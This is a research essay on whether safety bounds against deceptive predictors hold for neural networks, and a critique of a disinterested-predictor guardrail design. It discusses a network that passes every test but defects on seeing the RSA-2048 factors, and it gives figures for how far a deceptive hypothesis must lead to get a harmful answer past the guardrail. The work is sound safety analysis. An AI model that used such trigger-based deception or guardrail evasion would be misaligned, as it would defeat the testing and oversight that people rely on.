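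Another difference is that developers may freeze the parameters after training and then use the network. Deviations then have no effect on the parameters. c is therefore zero in the formula for the number of deviations, which then sets no limit.

Protection then has to come from tests beforehand. Kosoy's artificial environments could serve as rehearsals, each as long as the planned use. A network with a 0.3% chance of failing each rehearsal would pass a thousand in a row only about 5% of the time, so passing them all would be good evidence that the chance is below 0.3%. The evidence improves in proportion to the number of rehearsals. Kosoy described the resources required as prohibitive but not exponential.

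Hubinger answered that this works only for networks that fail at random. A network could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a public challenge in cryptography. Trainers who don't know the factors can't include them in a rehearsal, but the network can check them with one multiplication. It would pass every test, then fail once someone published the factors. Kosoy replied by returning to the question of whether trainers could keep a competitive system from recognising when training is over.

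Cohen agreed that the defence he proposed consists of error bounds and that neural networks have none. He suggested building on Gated Linear Networks, which do have them. He also observed that if deception were solved for perfect Bayesians but not for networks, better learning might eliminate it. Hubinger doubted that this would happen in practice, because developers with more computing power would rather run a larger version of an efficient method than come closer to exact Bayesian inference. This seems right, so more computing power won't by itself supply the missing rival hypotheses.

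Kosoy expects effective learning algorithms to approximate Bayesian inference, and so thinks the gap is narrower. On this view, one would have to prove that a given algorithm learns from a reasonable amount of data, relative to some rich prior, and then make it abstain when it is not confident. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian but doubted that its similarity to MAP prediction would yield error bounds.

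### Supplying the rivals

Kosoy proposed several ways to recover a set of rival hypotheses. Developers could train a population of networks from different random starting points, or add noise during training, and see where the networks' predictions differ. They could also take a particular forecast and train another network to make the opposite one. If the second network fits the past data about as easily as the first, the data are not enough to choose between the two forecasts, and the predictor should ask someone. This last method tests a single important forecast directly, without needing a rival that happens to make a different one.

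Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process behave alike, and probably become more alike as they get larger. Demski makes a similar point about what the prospectus calls the consensus algorithm, which trains many networks and gives an answer only when they agree. If one run in ten produces a safe network, Demski estimates that about ten runs give a high chance of getting one. With independent runs the chance is 65%, and reaching 95% takes 29 runs. If only one run in 10,000 is safe, reaching 95% takes about 30,000. But the runs are probably not independent. In the extreme case, the training method either always produces safe networks or never does, and we don't know which. If we think there is a 10% chance that the method is safe, a hundred runs still give only a 10% chance of getting a safe network.

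Even a safe network in the group would have to be at least as accurate as the others whenever it matters, or the group might drop it. Demski thinks this is unrealistic. If a brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningful settings each, a set certain to include an exact copy of one person's brain would already need 10^100 members. This estimate ignores how quickly data rule out bad candidates, so it is better as a warning about exact realizability than as a forecast of how many members the group would need.

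### Training as a cheap form of Solomonoff induction

The log prior ratio would have a clear meaning for networks if training them resembled weighing programs. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Kaarel and Dmitry Vaintrob, Lucius Bushnaq defends a rough argument that it does. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and simpler functions have more such settings because they fix fewer parameters. Suppose each parameter can take two values. A function that fixes 300 of them then has 1,024 times as many settings as one that fixes 310. If we pick a setting at random, the simpler function has a ten-bit advantage in prior probability, the same advantage that a program ten bits shorter has under the Solomonoff prior.

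On this picture, the log prior ratio between a deceptive and an honest network is the log of the number of settings that produce the deceptive one divided by the number that produce the honest one. Nobody in the discussion estimates this ratio, and Bushnaq says the argument is oversimplified and not rigorous.

Kaarel and Vaintrob object that gradient descent cannot reach every simple function. Suppose each example has 100 inputs, each zero or one, and the answer is whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Each example rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so little more than 100 examples identify the right one, and linear algebra finds it. Gradient descent struggles because a subset that is wrong by a single input gives the right answer only half the time, the same as guessing, so it has no gradual improvement to follow. Vaintrob says the solution the Bayesian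 prior prefers is not learnable in any interesting real-world case. Bushnaq agrees that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal.

This makes the prior odds a poor guide to which network will come out of training. Gradient descent may be unable to reach a deceptive planner with a very short description, but it may also be unable to reach the honest predictor. Arguments like Hubinger's about the length of goals therefore also need to show that gradient descent can get from a random starting point to a network with such a goal.

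Kaarel also describes early work suggesting that networks that learn small algebraic operations add up the outputs of many small circuits, each only slightly better than chance, much as Solomonoff induction adds up the forecasts of many programs. If larger networks work this way, one network contains a kind of mixture. But these circuits aren't complete honest forecasters, and they wouldn't necessarily take over after a deviation.

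In 2025 Bushnaq followed this with a post on a proof idea and another on how networks generalise to data unlike their training data. Both posts try to connect the theory behind Solomonoff induction with singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian updating over a network's parameters. The progress is therefore on Bayesian learning, and the step from there to gradient descent remains open. Even for Bayesian learning, Kaarel had noted that many networks probably generalise badly, so a sound theory has to explain why only some generalise well.

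### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), including Cohen, accept that a network only approximates Bayesian inference and base a safety argument on that. They design a network that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given a fixed body of data. They call it disinterested because its training never rewards it for the effects of its forecasts.

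The design first rewrites the data. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the rewritten data records only that the website made the claim, which is true, and leaves the shape of the Earth to be inferred. An ideal Bayesian posterior then weighs causal models, which are programs that specify what causes what, starting from a prior that might favour short descriptions. Training pushes a network towards the probabilities this posterior would give. When someone asks a question, separate software uses the network as a guardrail. It compares the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer being given, and withholds the answer if giving it would raise that probability too much.

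The posterior may well contain models of malicious agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the posterior malicious, since conditioning on data doesn't give it goals for its own outputs. If a malicious explanation came to dominate, they say, auditors could find it by asking the network to explain the data. The system would also become more cautious, because a hypothesis that correctly models a malicious agent predicts that the agent will do harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. The remaining danger they see is a malicious process hidden in the network's parameters, which gives plausible explanations and then underestimates harm at critical moments. The network would then be failing to match the posterior, and training penalises such failures.

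The argument about caution works well for hypotheses that describe malicious agents. A commenter on Demski's post gives the example of Dr Nefarious, who knows that people will ask a model what he is going to do. An accurate forecast of his next message could be harmful in itself, because he can choose the message with its readers in mind. A posterior that models Dr Nefarious accurately would predict harm from releasing the forecast, so the guardrail should block the release.

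### A hypothesis that lies about harm

The agents in a deceptive hypothesis choose its forecasts, including those of harm. Suppose the true hypothesis gives a 50% chance of harm if an answer goes out and 1% if it doesn't, while a deceptive hypothesis gives 1% in both cases. Suppose also that the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the odds of harm by half or more. Whether it withholds this answer depends on how far the deceptive hypothesis is ahead in posterior weight.

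| Lead of the deceptive hypothesis | Mixture's chance of harm if the answer goes out | Factor by which the odds of harm rise | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.00005% | 1.00005 | releases |
| 10 bits | 1.05% | 1.05 | releases |
| 5 bits | 2.5% | 2.5 | withholds |
| 0 bits | 25.5% | 34 | withholds |

The guardrail helps because a small minority of the weight can block an answer. In this case the true hypothesis needs only about 1% of the weight to block a harmful answer, so a deceptive hypothesis must be at least 6.6 bits ahead to get one released. Under a simple majority rule, any lead would be enough. But Christiano takes leads of 100 bits seriously, and the guardrail would not stop a harmful answer from a deceptive hypothesis that far ahead.

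The paper's formal conditions would not reveal the problem. Its safety theorem covers the network's departures from the posterior, and also assumes that the posterior's own guarded answers add little risk. That risk is calculated from the posterior itself, so if a deceptive hypothesis dominates, the calculated risk is low and the condition appears to hold. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior has no built-in preference between futures that the prior treats as equivalent, but they say this gives neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". The proof also holds for a prior that strongly favors a deceptive hypothesis.

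They say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards, and they assume a neutral prior, one that gives only a small share to mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan. Cohen and Christiano disagree about whether this assumption holds for simulated agents. The paper's example of a neutral prior is one that favours short descriptions, which is the kind Christiano's argument is about.

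Their claim that auditors could detect a malicious explanation holds up better. In their formalism, Bayes' rule determines each causal model's posterior probability, and the agents inside the model do not choose it. With the exact posterior, an auditor could list the programs with the most weight and find one that simulates a whole civilisation in order to forecast hospital admissions. The auditor would have to examine the programs themselves, because the same mixture would answer a plain-language question such as whether a strategic actor is choosing these forecasts. The agents could therefore make the answer reassuring.

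Because the data are fixed, a deceptive hypothesis also doesn't lose weight as soon as it deviates. Suppose it is 10 bits ahead and the guardrail releases a harmful answer. If harm followed and the predictor updated on that outcome, the odds would fall 50-fold, from 1024 to about 20, and the guardrail would withhold the next answer of this kind. Under the paper's rules, the outcome can only enter the data for a later training run. Until then, the system could release the same kind of answer any number of times.

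Bengio and colleagues fix the data because selecting predictors by what happens after people use them would favour predictors that steer events, as in the example of the bank. But fixing the data also removes the penalty for deviations, and the cap depends on that penalty.

### How rare dangerous networks are

The rest of the paper's argument concerns networks that fail to match the posterior. Its theorem is that the probability of training a dangerous network is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share.

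To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 users might take 100 false "safe" judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They call the 1% purely illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence.

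A planner would break the independence assumption. A network that had a harmful goal and worked out how to reach it could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. R would then be at least the share of networks that contain such a planner. That share could be very small, but it is not calculated by multiplying 1% by itself 10,000 times. Hubinger argues that arbitrary goals can be specified briefly, which is a reason to think the share is not negligible.

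C raises a similar question. Training never rewards harm, so Bengio and colleagues argue that it could favour dangerous networks only if danger happened to correlate with some feature that affects training. Simplicity might be such a feature, if planners with simple goals are easier to find than honest predictors with the same loss. They propose testing part of this by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with nearly equal loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, since the search could miss a network that becomes dangerous only after a rare signal.

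The calculation also depends on how many errors the harm requires. The paper limits its claims to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. For a harm that follows from a single false "safe" judgment, the same illustrative figure gives a share of 1%.
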